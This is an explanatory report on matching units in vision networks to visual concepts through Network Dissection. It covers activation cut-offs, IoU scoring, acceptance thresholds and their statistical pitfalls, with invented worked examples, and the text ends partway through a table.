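# Matching Units in Vision Networks to Visual Concepts: Activation Cut-offs, Scores and Acceptance Thresholds

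## How a unit is matched to a visual concept

A neural network that processes images contains thousands of small components, some of which are active mainly where one recognisable thing appears, such as a lamp, a dog or a patch of grass. Unit labelling means finding and naming these components. Researchers run the network on images in which people have marked the lamps and dogs, record where each component is active, and measure how much the active areas overlap with the marked ones. If a component's active areas overlap enough with the marked lamps, researchers label it "lamp".

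The component matched to a concept is usually called a "unit". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word for any part of a network whose response to an input is a single number. This includes a neuron, a channel of a convolutional network, a direction (a weighted sum of neurons) and a feature of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are non-zero at a time.

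Most of the classic results concern channels. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of the image, so one channel outputs a grid of numbers, its activation map. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies VGG-16, an image classifier whose last convolutional layer has 512 channels. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each of these channels outputs a 14 by 14 map, in which a high number means the channel responds strongly to that part of the image.

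Researchers record the activations on a set of images called the probe dataset. Each concept in it has a concept mask, which for "lamp" consists of the pixels that annotators marked as lamp. Some concepts, such as "kitchen", describe the whole image, so their masks cover all of it.

### Why researchers label units

The oldest reason for matching units to concepts is curiosity about what a network has learned. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues trained a network to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014). They showed online workers the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and asked what the images had in common. In one late layer they found 15 units for buildings and 6 for lamps, although the network had received no object labels.

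Labels also help explain what happens when units in a network are switched off. Bau and colleagues switched off the units of their scene classifier one at a time to find those that mattered most for recognising ski resorts. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, which fell to 64.0% when these four units were removed and to 53.5% when the top 20 were removed. Guessing would give 50%. Removing the top 20 barely changed accuracy over all 365 scene classes. In an image generator, switching off the 20 units that best matched trees removed about half of the tree pixels from its pictures of churches.

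The removal showed that the units had an effect, whereas a label shows only that a unit and a concept coincide. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that this can happen because of background cues or because two things tend to appear together.

Labelled units could also become a tool for scientific discovery. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of DINOv3, a large vision model, without using any concept labels. They then checked whether its features matched object classes that people had annotated. The features recovered known classes, so the same method might find traits in animal photographs that no biologist has named, but they leave that to future work.

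Most later work builds on the procedure in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which had another purpose, to compare networks by counting how many different concepts the units in a layer match. To test whether this count is meaningful, Bau, Zhou and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units. The rotation mixes the units together but loses no information, and a suitably adjusted network classifies exactly as before. The count fell by 80%, so it does not measure classification accuracy.

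### The Network Dissection procedure

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) note in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the journal version of the Network Dissection paper, that asking people to look at every unit becomes impractical for large networks. Network Dissection instead uses Broden ("broadly and densely labeled"), a dataset that people annotated once. Broden merges five existing collections and holds 1,197 concepts, including 584 objects, 468 kinds of scene and 11 colours, each with at least ten images. A pixel can carry several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

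The researcher first runs the network over every image in Broden and stores each unit's activation map. This needs no further training.

The next step is to set the unit's activation cut-off, the value above which the unit counts as active. Bau and colleagues pool the unit's activations over every map position and every image, and take the value that 0.5% of them exceed. If the probe dataset had 1,000 images and the maps were 14 by 14, the unit would have 196,000 activations, and its cut-off would be the value that 980 of them exceed. That is about one active position per image on average, but a lamp unit will have many active positions in a few images and none in most. Each unit gets its own cut-off, so units with large activations and units with small ones are active equally often.

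The map is still much coarser than the concept mask, so the procedure enlarges it to the mask's resolution by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between map positions with weighted averages of the neighbouring values. Each pixel of the enlarged map becomes 1 if it reaches the cut-off and 0 otherwise. With 14 positions across 224 pixels, each position covers a block 16 pixels wide, so the active region can follow an object's outline only roughly. The share of active pixels is close to, but not exactly, 0.5% because the cut-off comes from the small maps but is applied to the enlarged ones.

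The result is a black-and-white picture of where the unit is active, and the procedure compares it with every concept mask in turn. The score is intersection over union, or IoU: the area that is both active and labelled, divided by the area that is either. Both areas are totals over the dataset:

IoU = (sum over images of |active ∩ concept|) / (sum over images of |active ∪ concept|)

For example, a hypothetical lamp unit might be scored on three images. In the first, the unit is active on 1,000 pixels, the lamp covers 2,000, and they share 800, so their union is 2,200. The second has no lamp, but the unit is active on 300 pixels. The third has a lamp of 500 pixels, but the unit is inactive. The intersections total 800 and the unions total 3,000, so the IoU is 0.27. Averaging the three images' IoUs would have given 0.12. Summing first gives more weight to large objects, and images with neither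 a lamp nor any activity do not affect the score.

The sums for a concept run only over images that have at least one label of the concept's category. "Lamp" is an object, so only images with some object label count towards its score. This restriction is needed because Broden combines collections made for different purposes, and the close-ups in its texture collection have no object labels. If a lamp appeared in one of them, a lamp unit would be active there without a lamp mask to match, and the missing annotation would lower the unit's score. The cut-off, however, comes from all the images, so a unit's active fraction on the images that count for a given concept can be well above or below 0.5%.

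Each unit now has 1,197 scores. The procedure keeps the concept with the highest score and accepts the unit as a detector of that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. Scores in this field are generally low, so this acceptance threshold is less lenient than it sounds. The units that Bau, Zhou and colleagues chose to display on the project page of *Network Dissection* have IoUs between 0.058 and 0.293.

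Several units can have the same label, so one can count either the matched units or the distinct concepts they cover. A results page from MIT CSAIL, where the method originated, lists 99 matched units in a layer of 256, covering 61 concepts. Six of the units are labelled "tree" and five "grass". Bau and colleagues compare layers and networks by the number of unique detectors, which is the number of distinct concepts, 61 in this case.

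### The two-by-two table

Once activity and concept are both yes-or-no, every pixel falls into one of four cells. For the lamp unit and its three images, which have 150,528 pixels between them, the cells look like this:

| | Lamp | No lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 800 | 500 |
| Unit inactive | 1,700 | 147,528 |

All the scores that work on yes-or-no data are calculated from these four numbers. IoU is the top-left cell divided by the sum of all the cells except the bottom-right one, or 800 / (800 + 500 + 1,700) = 0.27. Precision is the share of the active area that carries the concept, or 800 / (800 + 500) = 0.62. Recall is the share of the concept's area on which the unit is active, or 800 / (800 + 1,700) = 0.32. IoU can never be higher than precision or recall, because it has the same numerator and a denominator at least as large.

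The active fraction, α, is the total of the table's top row as a share of all pixels, here 0.009. The concept frequency, p, is the total of the left column as a share of all pixels, here 0.017.

The count in the bottom-right cell is far larger than the other three, as it is for almost any object, and this is a good reason for IoU to leave it out. Plain accuracy, the share of pixels on which unit and concept agree, includes it. The lamp unit has an accuracy of 98.5%, but a unit that was never active would have 98.3%.

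The table also shows a limit of checking labels with human raters. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. They included only units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older classifier they had trained on scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has too few words for the simple colours and textures that matter there. The results for the later layer are respectable, but the raters saw only places where the unit was active, which is the top row of the table, so a unit that missed nine lamps out of ten would have passed.

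### Four candidate labels for a "pets" unit

The cells can hold whole images instead of pixels. Oikarinen and colleagues use a six-image example to show how the scores differ. The images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the candidate labels are "dog", "cat", "pet" and "animal". The unit is active only on the two dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Active, with concept | Active, without | Concept, but inactive | Precision | Recall | IoU |
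|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision is perfect for both "animal" and "pet", because everything that activates the unit is an animal, so a researcher who looked only at precision could pick a label that is far too broad. Recall is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", because the unit is active on every dog and every cat, so relying on recall alone could lead to a label that is too narrow. Only IoU is highest for "pet" alone. Oikarinen and colleagues later turned this observation into two general tests for scores, one that removes labels from a correct concept and one that adds them.

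If "pet" is removed from the list, the best match is "dog" by IoU, with a score of 0.67, and "animal" by precision, while "dog" and "cat" tie by recall. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit will not score well if Broden lacks the concept it matches. This is true when Broden has no closely related concept, but otherwise the unit can score quite well under the related concept's name. The 0.67 for "dog" is far above any acceptance threshold in use.

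### Why papers swap precision and recall

In the original version of this example, the names of the precision and recall columns are swapped, but the arithmetic is the same.

Precision and recall come from the evaluation of predictions. Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that were predicted. To apply them to a unit and a concept, researchers have to choose which of the two to treat as the prediction, and they have chosen differently.

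Some researchers treat the unit as a detector. They take the annotations as the truth and the unit's activity as a prediction of where a concept, such as a lamp, appears. Precision is then the share of those predictions that are correct. Zhou and colleagues used the word this way in 2014, for the percentage of a unit's top images that fitted the label, and Klotz and colleagues also use it this way.

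On the other view, the unit's behaviour is the fact to be explained, and the label is a hypothesis about it. Someone who knows only the label "lamp" would predict that the unit is active wherever there is a lamp. Precision therefore becomes the share of lamps on which the unit is active, and recall becomes the share of the unit's activations that occur on lamps. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) defines the terms this way for neurons in language models. Oikarinen and colleagues use the same definitions in NeuronEval, their framework for comparing scores. They call the two views "classification" and "simulation", and say that the choice between them is arbitrary.

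All this affects AUC, a score that uses the full range of activation, but not IoU, because IoU counts the two kinds of mistake equally. NeuronEval lists the detector version of AUC as "inverse AUC".

From here on, this report treats the unit as a detector of the concept. Precision is the share of the unit's active area, or of the images that activate it, that contains the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's area, or of the images containing it, on which the unit is active. NeuronEval uses "recall" for what this report calls precision, so this report treats its finding that "recall" cannot distinguish a correct label from one that is too generic as a finding about precision.

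### What the researcher has to choose

Even with the same network, probe dataset and masks, the label a unit gets and the number of units matched to concepts depend on the activation cut-off, the score and the acceptance threshold. Published papers choose these quite differently.

| Work | Counts as active | Score | Accepted if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (2014) | the 60 images with the strongest response | precision, judged by people | above 75% |
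| Bau and colleagues (2017) | top 0.5% of activations | IoU | above 0.04 |
| Bau and colleagues (2020) | top 1% of activations | IoU | above 0.04 |
| Klotz and colleagues (2026) | any activation above zero | F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall | no threshold |

The last row has no threshold because Klotz and colleagues start from the concept rather than the unit. Their basic one-to-one matching gives each concept the sparse-autoencoder feature that fits it best, however poor the fit. The 2020 version of Network Dissection also changed the source of the masks from human annotators to a segmentation model. Its run script, *dissect_all.sh*, sets the cut-off to 0.01 and the threshold to 0.04 in its opening lines, where anyone can edit them.

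The effect of the acceptance threshold depends on the activation cut-off. Suppose a much stricter cut-off left the invented lamp unit active on only 100 pixels, all of them on a lamp. Its precision would rise from 0.62 to 1, but its IoU would fall to 100 / 2,500 = 0.04. The procedure would reject the unit because its IoU must exceed 0.04.

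## Choosing the activation cut-off

A unit's activations vary continuously, with no natural boundary between "inactive" and "active", so the researcher has to choose a cut-off. Most researchers count a fixed top fraction of each unit's activations as active. Others fit the cut-off to each unit and concept, tune it on units whose concept is known, or label several ranges of activation separately instead of using a single cut-off. The choice affects both the unit's label and its score.

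### A fixed top fraction

Bau and colleagues gave no reason for choosing the top 0.5% of activations in Network Dissection. They raised the fraction to 1% in 2020, again without explaining the choice in their main text. The top 0.5% is still the usual cut-off. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) use it for their main experiments in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, citing earlier practice.

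Good arguments support using a fraction, though not these two fractions in particular. A fraction makes every unit active equally often. The cut-off also does not depend on the concept, so every candidate label for a unit is scored against the same active area.

The drawback is that this cut-off limits the IoU of units that match large concepts. Suppose that sky covers 10% of the pixels in the probe dataset. A unit that is active on 0.5% of the pixels can overlap with at most a twentieth of the sky, so its IoU with "sky" cannot exceed 0.05, even if the unit is never active on anything else. A lamp unit is not limited in this way, because lamps cover far fewer pixels.

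The two studies by Bau and colleagues do not isolate the effect of doubling the fraction, because the later one also changed several other settings. In 2020 they scored the units of VGG-16 on held-out images from Places365, the scene dataset on which the network was trained. Their segmentation model, which assigns a concept to every pixel, supplied masks for 1,825 concepts, including extra "part" concepts for the top, bottom, left and right half of each object. The segmentation model makes many mistakes (its mean IoU was 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts), so when a unit and a mask disagree, the mask may be wrong.

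The 2020 study also used its cut-offs to paint doors into generated pictures of churches. Bau and colleagues raised the activations of 20 door units to their cut-off values at the chosen spot, so a stricter cut-off would have raised them further.

They used a different cut-off for a third task, classifying whole images. One unit matched airplanes in scene photographs with an IoU of 0.09 at the top 1% cut-off. To test whether it could also pick out images of airplanes in ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs, they counted an image as an airplane if the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. This gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. A unit with a modest IoU can therefore classify whole images well if the cut-off suits the task.

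### A cut-off fitted to each unit and concept

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, did give a reason for their cut-off. They studied generative adversarial networks, which produce images instead of classifying them, and wanted the cut-off to be as informative as possible about the concept. For each pair of unit and concept, they chose the cut-off t with the highest information quality ratio:

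ratio(t) = I(active at t; concept) / H(active at t, concept)

The numerator is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether the unit is active at a pixel reduces uncertainty about whether the pixel shows the concept. The denominator is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both together. The ratio is 0 if activity and concept are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

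An invented sofa unit shows how this works. Out of 1,000 pixels, 100 show a sofa, and the researcher compares three cut-offs:

| Active pixels | On sofa | Not on sofa | Information quality ratio | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 90 | 210 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The 0.5% rule would choose the strictest cut-off, which produces no false alarms but misses 95 of the sofa pixels. The loosest cut-off finds most of the sofa but also includes many pixels outside it. The middle cut-off has the highest ratio and the highest IoU.

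The ratio would also be high for a unit that is active everywhere except on sofas, since its activity is just as informative about where sofas are. But such a unit would have an IoU of zero with "sofa", so the procedure would not label it "sofa".

Fitting a cut-off requires a second set of annotated images, because choosing it on the same images used for scoring would make the score too high. Bau and colleagues used a separate validation set. Each candidate label also gets its own cut-off, so the unit no longer has a single active area that a researcher can look at. Scores from fitted cut-offs are also not comparable with scores at the top 0.5%. Bau and colleagues show a unit that matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, higher than any IoU shown on the *Network Dissection* project page, but the unit belongs to a generator of dining rooms, where tables take up much of the picture.

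To check the labels, between five and nine online workers described what the highlighted patches had in common for each of 512 units in a network that generates images of living rooms. They agreed on a word for 201 units. The procedure gave 154 of these a label with an IoU above 0.05, and most raters accepted the label for 149 of the 154 (97%). This is much higher than the 71% for AlexNet in 2017, but it is hard to credit the fitted cut-off with the difference. The network and images were also different, and the check left out the other 47 units, which had no label above 0.05. In 2020 Bau and colleagues used a fixed top-1% cut-off on the same type of generator, and did not say why they had stopped fitting it.

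A compromise is to tune a single top fraction for all units, using some units whose correct label is known in advance. Oikarinen and colleagues count a classifier's outputs as units, including the output for "dog", which is supposed to be high for dogs. A researcher could try several fractions on such outputs, keep the one that most often recovers the right class, and apply it to the rest of the network. The annotations then affect only the choice of fraction, and all of a unit's candidate labels are still scored against the same active area. The weakness is the assumption that hidden units behave like outputs. An output unit for a common class may need a much larger fraction than a hidden unit that responds to door handles.

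### What happens when the fraction grows

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) measured how much the fraction matters. They used labels that combine up to three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, such as "(cat OR car) AND white". These labels come from Mu and Andreas's Compositional Explanations (2020), which extends Network Dissection by searching for the formula with the highest IoU.

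La Rosa and colleagues labelled 100 randomly chosen units using six top fractions of their activations: 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. As the fraction grew, the share of colour labels rose and the share of object labels fell. They then repeated the test with ranges that started just above zero and contained the weakest activations, which gave a different mix of categories.

One possible explanation is that a lower cut-off makes the active area larger, which favours large concepts. La Rosa and colleagues think this cannot be the whole cause, for three reasons. A larger active area also overlaps more with small concepts, whose IoU should approach 1 sooner than that of large ones. Colours and objects have similar average areas, yet their shares moved in opposite directions. Finally, high and low ranges of equal size led to different labels.

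The argument about small concepts no longer holds once the active area is larger than the concept. Enlarging the active area further then increases the union but not the overlap, so the IoU falls.

The similar areas of colours and objects are also less telling than they seem, because IoU sums over the whole dataset. A colour and an object may fill similar areas in the images where they appear, but colours appear in far more images. La Rosa and colleagues took their annotations from Broden, where every pixel has one of 11 colours, so that a colour covers 9% of the pixels on average. Broden's 584 objects have to share the pixels among them, which leaves roughly 0.2% for each. With these two averages one can work out the highest IoU that any unit could reach at each fraction, which it does when the smaller area lies entirely inside the larger:

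| Top fraction | Average object (0.2% of pixels) | Average colour (9% of pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.18 |

Size alone therefore favours objects at the two smallest fractions and colours at all the others, which matches the direction of the shift that La Rosa and colleagues found. Individual concepts vary a lot around these averages. Common objects such as buildings cover much more than 0.2%, and a formula with OR covers more than any one of its concepts. Even so, the growing share of colours is only weak evidence that units respond to different concepts at different levels of activation.

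The comparison between high and low ranges is much better evidence. Ranges of equal size have the same maximum IoU for any given concept, so size cannot explain why their labels differ. It is still unclear whether weak activations match a different concept or no concept.

### Five ranges instead of one cut-off

La Rosa and colleagues propose labeling the whole spectrum of a unit's activations. Their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, sorts all of the unit's non-zero activations into five groups with K-Means, an algorithm that puts each value into the group whose average is nearest. Each group covers a range of activations, and a pixel counts as active for a range if its activation falls within it. The method then searches, for each range, for the formula with the highest IoU.

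La Rosa and colleagues preferred clusters to equal percentiles because a percentile boundary could split the activations of one concept. They settled on five clusters because more mostly repeated the same labels with lower scores. Labelling five ranges would normally take five times as long as the original search, which already took about an hour per unit. They therefore used the sizes and outlines of the masks to estimate the highest IoU each formula could reach, and skipped formulas that could not have the highest score. This cut the number of formulas to score exactly from about 39,700 per unit to 129, and the time to under two minutes.

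They applied the method to the last layer of ResNet-18, a classifier trained on scenes. They also checked how often the network's prediction changed when they masked the activations in each range:

| Range of activations | Mean IoU | Default labels | Predictions changed by masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% | 12.3% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% | 11.6% |
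| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% | 13.8% |
| Top 0.5% | 0.08 | – | 12.9% |

Network Dissection, which uses single-concept labels, had a mean IoU of 0.05 on the same layer. All five ranges score higher, and the lowest activation range scores more than five times as high. This does not mean that weak activations are the easiest to explain.

Part of the gain comes from the longer labels, since a formula with three concepts can fit any area better than a single concept can. Three-concept labels already reach 0.08 at the top 0.5%, so 0.09 in the highest range is hardly an improvement. The highest range does take in more activations than the top 0.5%, which raises precision from 0.15 to 0.22, while recall (La Rosa and colleagues call it Detection Accuracy) stays at 0.18.

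In the lowest range, by contrast, IoU is high because broad ranges overlap with common concepts by chance, so the labels in this range are very general.

### Default labels

La Rosa and colleagues found that many units had the same few formulas as labels for their lowest range. Most were unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", sometimes with a common concept like "sky" added. Almost every image contains at least one of the concepts in such a formula.

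To find out where these labels came from, La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, whose units cannot have learned any concept. All five ranges got such labels. The search always returns the best formula it can find, and when the activations follow no concept, that formula is one that covers a lot of the dataset. They call these default labels, and describe a range that has one as "unspecialized".

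In a sample of 128 units from the trained ResNet-18, 93% had a default label in the lowest range, 37% in the second and none in the two highest. In DenseNet-161, another scene classifier, the shares from the lowest range to the highest were 5%, 60%, 95%, 30% and 5%. The patterns differ because the ResNet-18 layer ends in a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, so activations near zero are the lowest. The DenseNet layer has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative and values near zero fall in the middle. Activations near zero are therefore the uninformative ones, whether or not they are the lowest.

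Mean IoU follows the same pattern, and within a network it is highest in the activation ranges with the least informative labels. In DenseNet-161, it is 0.26 in the second and third ranges, where most labels are defaults, but 0.14 in the lowest range and 0.11 in the highest. A researcher who chose the cut-off by maximising mean IoU would therefore choose a range with uninformative labels.

La Rosa and colleagues take their masking results as evidence that the network uses the full spectrum of activations, since masking even the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions. This suggests that activations can matter to a network without matching any annotated concept. But the researchers did not compare the result with masking the same number of activations at random, so some of the changes may come from the disturbance itself. Their figures also give some support to the old convention, because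 masking the whole highest range, which includes the top 0.5% and more, changed only 0.9 percentage points more predictions than masking the top 0.5% alone.

In the range between the default cut-offs and the strongest activations, La Rosa and colleagues describe a pattern they call progressive specialization. Weaker activations match general concepts such as buildings and sky, and stronger ones match more specific objects. For example, one unit matched streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. The weaker activations often lie around the object that the stronger ones cover. Some of this is unavoidable, because enlarging a coarse activation map by interpolation surrounds every peak with a band of intermediate values, which falls on whatever is next to the object.

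Other units matched unrelated things at different activation levels, such as windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues judged the labels of 128 units by hand, and about 85% had unrelated labels among their five ranges. Mu and Andreas had found unrelated concepts in 31% of units when they looked only at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that such judgements are subjective, but the gap is large. A label from the top 0.5% describes a unit when it is most active, and for most units it does not apply to the rest of the range.

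### Activation ranges in work from 2025

In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) kept the five ranges but replaced the human annotations with masks from a segmentation model that accepts any list of concepts. With human annotations, the mean IoU of 512 units in ResNet-18 fell from 0.22 in the lowest range to 0.07 in the highest, much as in 2023. They again found fixed, uninformative labels in the lowest ranges, where the search defaulted to "building" with human annotations and to "person" with the model's masks.

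La Rosa and Gilpin also studied a network that classifies bird species, and there the set of masks that scored better depended on the activation range. In the lowest range, masks from a model with a fixed vocabulary of everyday concepts had the higher IoU, 0.39 against 0.36. In the highest range, the open-vocabulary masks, which included species, colours and body parts, had the higher IoU, 0.08 against 0.03. La Rosa and Gilpin explain that weak activations match general things like water and sky, which both vocabularies contain. At a loose cut-off, the fixed vocabulary would have looked better, even though its labels for this network were often just "bird" or "animal".

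In the other 2025 paper, on optimal explanations, La Rosa and Gilpin tested whether the usual search finds the best formula. That search builds formulas one concept at a time and keeps only the five best at each step, so it can miss a good combination. Their own algorithm is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU. At the top 0.5%, the usual search returned a formula other than the optimal one for 9% of the sampled units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. With the clustering method's highest range, which is broader, the figure for DenseNet-161 was still 33%.

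However, the mean IoU of the ResNet-18 units whose formula changed rose only from 0.073 to 0.077. When the best few formulas have such similar scores, a slightly different cut-off could easily change which one ranks first.

### Signs of a poor cut-off

If a large share of a layer's units get the same label, the cut-off may be too low. A layer may well contain several tree detectors, but if half of its units are labelled "black OR blue OR grey", the cut-off is probably letting in activations that follow no concept. To check, the researcher can run the same procedure, with the same cut-off and masks, on a copy of the network with random weights. If the trained network's units mostly get the same labels as the random network's, the cut-off is too low.

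A unit's label can depend on which activations are counted, so it may change between neighbouring cut-offs. Bau and colleagues describe a unit in their network for generating living-room images. People labelled it "sofa" after looking at the 20 images that activated it most, while the automatic procedure, which counted activations across 1,000 images, labelled it "ceiling". Both labels were accurate for the activations they covered.

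Changing the cut-off can change a unit's label. Suppose that out of 100,000 pixels, 2,000 show a sofa and 10,000 a ceiling. At the top 1%, the unit is active on 1,000 pixels, of which 500 are sofa and 300 ceiling. Its IoU is 0.20 with "sofa" and 0.03 with "ceiling". At the top 5%, it is active on 5,000 pixels, of which 900 are sofa and 3,000 ceiling. The IoU with "sofa" falls to 0.15 and the IoU with "ceiling" rises to 0.25, so the label changes from "sofa" to "ceiling". A researcher who tried only one of these cut-offs would have confidently reported the label it produced.

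Some changes of label are harmless. A switch from "sofa" to "ottoman" may only reflect how finely the annotators divided up furniture. But if the label switches from "sofa" to "ceiling", the unit has no single label over that range of cut-offs, and the researcher should either report the cut-off with the label or leave the unit out.

Stable labels do not guarantee a good cut-off, because default labels are also very stable. La Rosa and Gilpin found that labels from human annotations and from the segmentation model agreed on 86% of concepts in the lowest range and 91% in the second, but on only 56% in the highest. Agreement was therefore greatest where the labels were least informative. A label should both survive a small change in the cut-off and be one that an untrained network would not have received.

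## What an IoU score means when little of the image is active

After choosing the cut-off, the researcher usually scores each concept by IoU. At the top 0.5% of activations, the sky unit from the previous section could not score above 0.05, even though it was active only on sky. A unit with 95% of its active area outside its concept can also score 0.05. Interpreting such a score requires knowing the highest score the unit could have reached, the score an unrelated unit would get, and the unit's precision and recall. The worked examples below are calculated from the definition of IoU and are not measurements of real units.

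### The highest possible score

When the smaller of the two areas lies entirely inside the larger, the overlap is the smaller area and the union is the larger one. For an active fraction α and a concept frequency p, this gives the maximum used in the previous section:

highest IoU = min(α, p) / max(α, p)

A unit can therefore reach an IoU of 1 only if its active area is exactly as large as the concept. With α = 0.005 and an acceptance threshold of 0.04, the concept must cover at least 0.04 × 0.005 = 0.02% of the pixels and at most 0.005 / 0.04 = 12.5%. No unit can pass for a concept outside this range, however well it matches. The range moves with the cut-off:

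| Active fraction | Smallest concept that can pass | Largest concept that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02% of pixels | 12.5% of pixels |
| 0.01 | 0.04% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | no limit |

At an active fraction of 0.05, a label that covered every pixel would have an IoU of 0.05 with every unit, so every unit would pass the acceptance threshold.

Some common concepts are near or beyond the upper limit. ADE20K, a collection of annotated scenes, is one of the sources of Broden, and its class list *objectInfo150.txt* gives the share of pixels that each class covers. From these shares one can work out the highest IoU at the top 0.5% and the precision a unit would need to reach 0.04:

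| Concept | Share of pixels | Highest IoU | Precision needed for 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 15.8% | 0.03 | impossible |
| Building | 10.7% | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Sky | 8.8% | 0.06 | 0.71 |
| Floor | 6.2% | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| An object covering 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 | 0.08 |

The same threshold is therefore very strict for buildings and very lenient for objects that cover about as much area as the unit does. Bau and colleagues describe IoU as comparable across networks. This is reasonable for a single concept if the cut-off and the images stay the same, but an IoU of 0.05 is close to the highest possible score for "building" and a poor score for the object in the last row.

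A similar problem affects saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's decision. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) compares compact and diffuse maps on 1,401 photographs in which the annotated object fills 44% of the image on average. The diffuse maps had higher IoU at all three cut-offs. On the 186 photographs with objects smaller than 10% of the image, the paper's proposed compact map was best at two of the three cut-offs. The paper attributes this map's low overall IoU to the large objects and the fixed cut-off, not to the quality of the maps.

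Both α and p must be measured on the images that the score sums over. For textures, Network Dissection uses only images with a texture label, which are about a tenth of Broden. An average texture covers roughly 0.2% of the whole dataset but about 2% of these images. A unit that is active on 0.5% of all pixels, with half of that activity on texture images, is active on about 2.3% of their pixels. Its highest possible IoU with an average texture is therefore above 0.9, not the 0.5 or so that the whole-dataset figures would give.

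*Net2Vec* (2018), which studies how single channels and combinations of channels encode concepts, restricts the images further, to those that contain the concept, so false alarms in other images don't affect the score. The invented lamp unit from the first section had an IoU of 0.27 over three images, one of them without a lamp. Without that image, its IoU would be 0.30. If there were ten images like that one, the IoU over all the images would fall to 0.14, but the IoU over the lamp images would still be 0.30. Scores from the two procedures are therefore not comparable.

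### The score of an unrelated unit

Suppose a unit's activity has nothing to do with a concept. The unit is then active on the same fraction of pixels inside the concept as outside it, so its recall equals α and its precision equals p. The overlap is αp, and the expected IoU is:

chance IoU = αp / (α + p − αp)

Ecologists call IoU the "Jaccard index" and use it to measure how often two species occur at the same sites. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* proves this formula for two independent species and defines a centred index that subtracts the value expected by chance.

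For a unit with α = 0.005 and a concept with p = 0.05, chance IoU is about 0.005. If α and p are both 0.5, it is 0.33, and it can be higher still. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* lists pairs of frequencies for which unrelated species score about 0.5, such as when one species occurs at 67 of 100 sites and the other at 65.

Chance IoU can never exceed the smaller of α and p. At the top 0.5%, a threshold of 0.04 is therefore at least eight times the chance value for any concept. At looser cut-offs this margin disappears:

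| Active fraction | Chance IoU for a concept covering 5% | Concepts for which chance IoU exceeds 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | none |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.026 | those covering more than 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.048 | those covering more than 4.2% |

The same acceptance threshold therefore does not work for two very different cut-offs. Even at a strict cut-off, the formula gives the average chance score for one concept chosen in advance. Network Dissection keeps the highest-scoring of 1,197 concepts, so the label it gives a unit unrelated to any of them will usually score above that label's chance value.

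The formula also fits the high IoU scores of weak activations. In one comparison by La Rosa and Gilpin, the mean IoU in the lowest activation range was 0.08 with human annotations and 0.28 with masks from a segmentation model called OpenSeed. Recall was almost the same, at 0.36 and 0.37, while precision rose from 0.09 to 0.52. Activity unrelated to the concept would produce this pattern, because its recall is α for every concept and its precision rises with the area the label covers.

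### Two different units with the same IoU

IoU depends only on precision and recall. Write A for the active area, C for the concept's area and I for their overlap. Precision is I / A, recall is I / C, and IoU is I / (A + C − I). Turning the last fraction upside down gives A / I + C / I − 1, so:

1 / IoU = 1 / precision + 1 / recall − 1

Consider two units that are each active on 5,000 out of a million pixels, so that α = 0.005:

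| | Building unit | Door-handle unit |
|---|---|---|
| Concept's area | 50,000 pixels (p = 0.05) | 500 pixels (p = 0.0005) |
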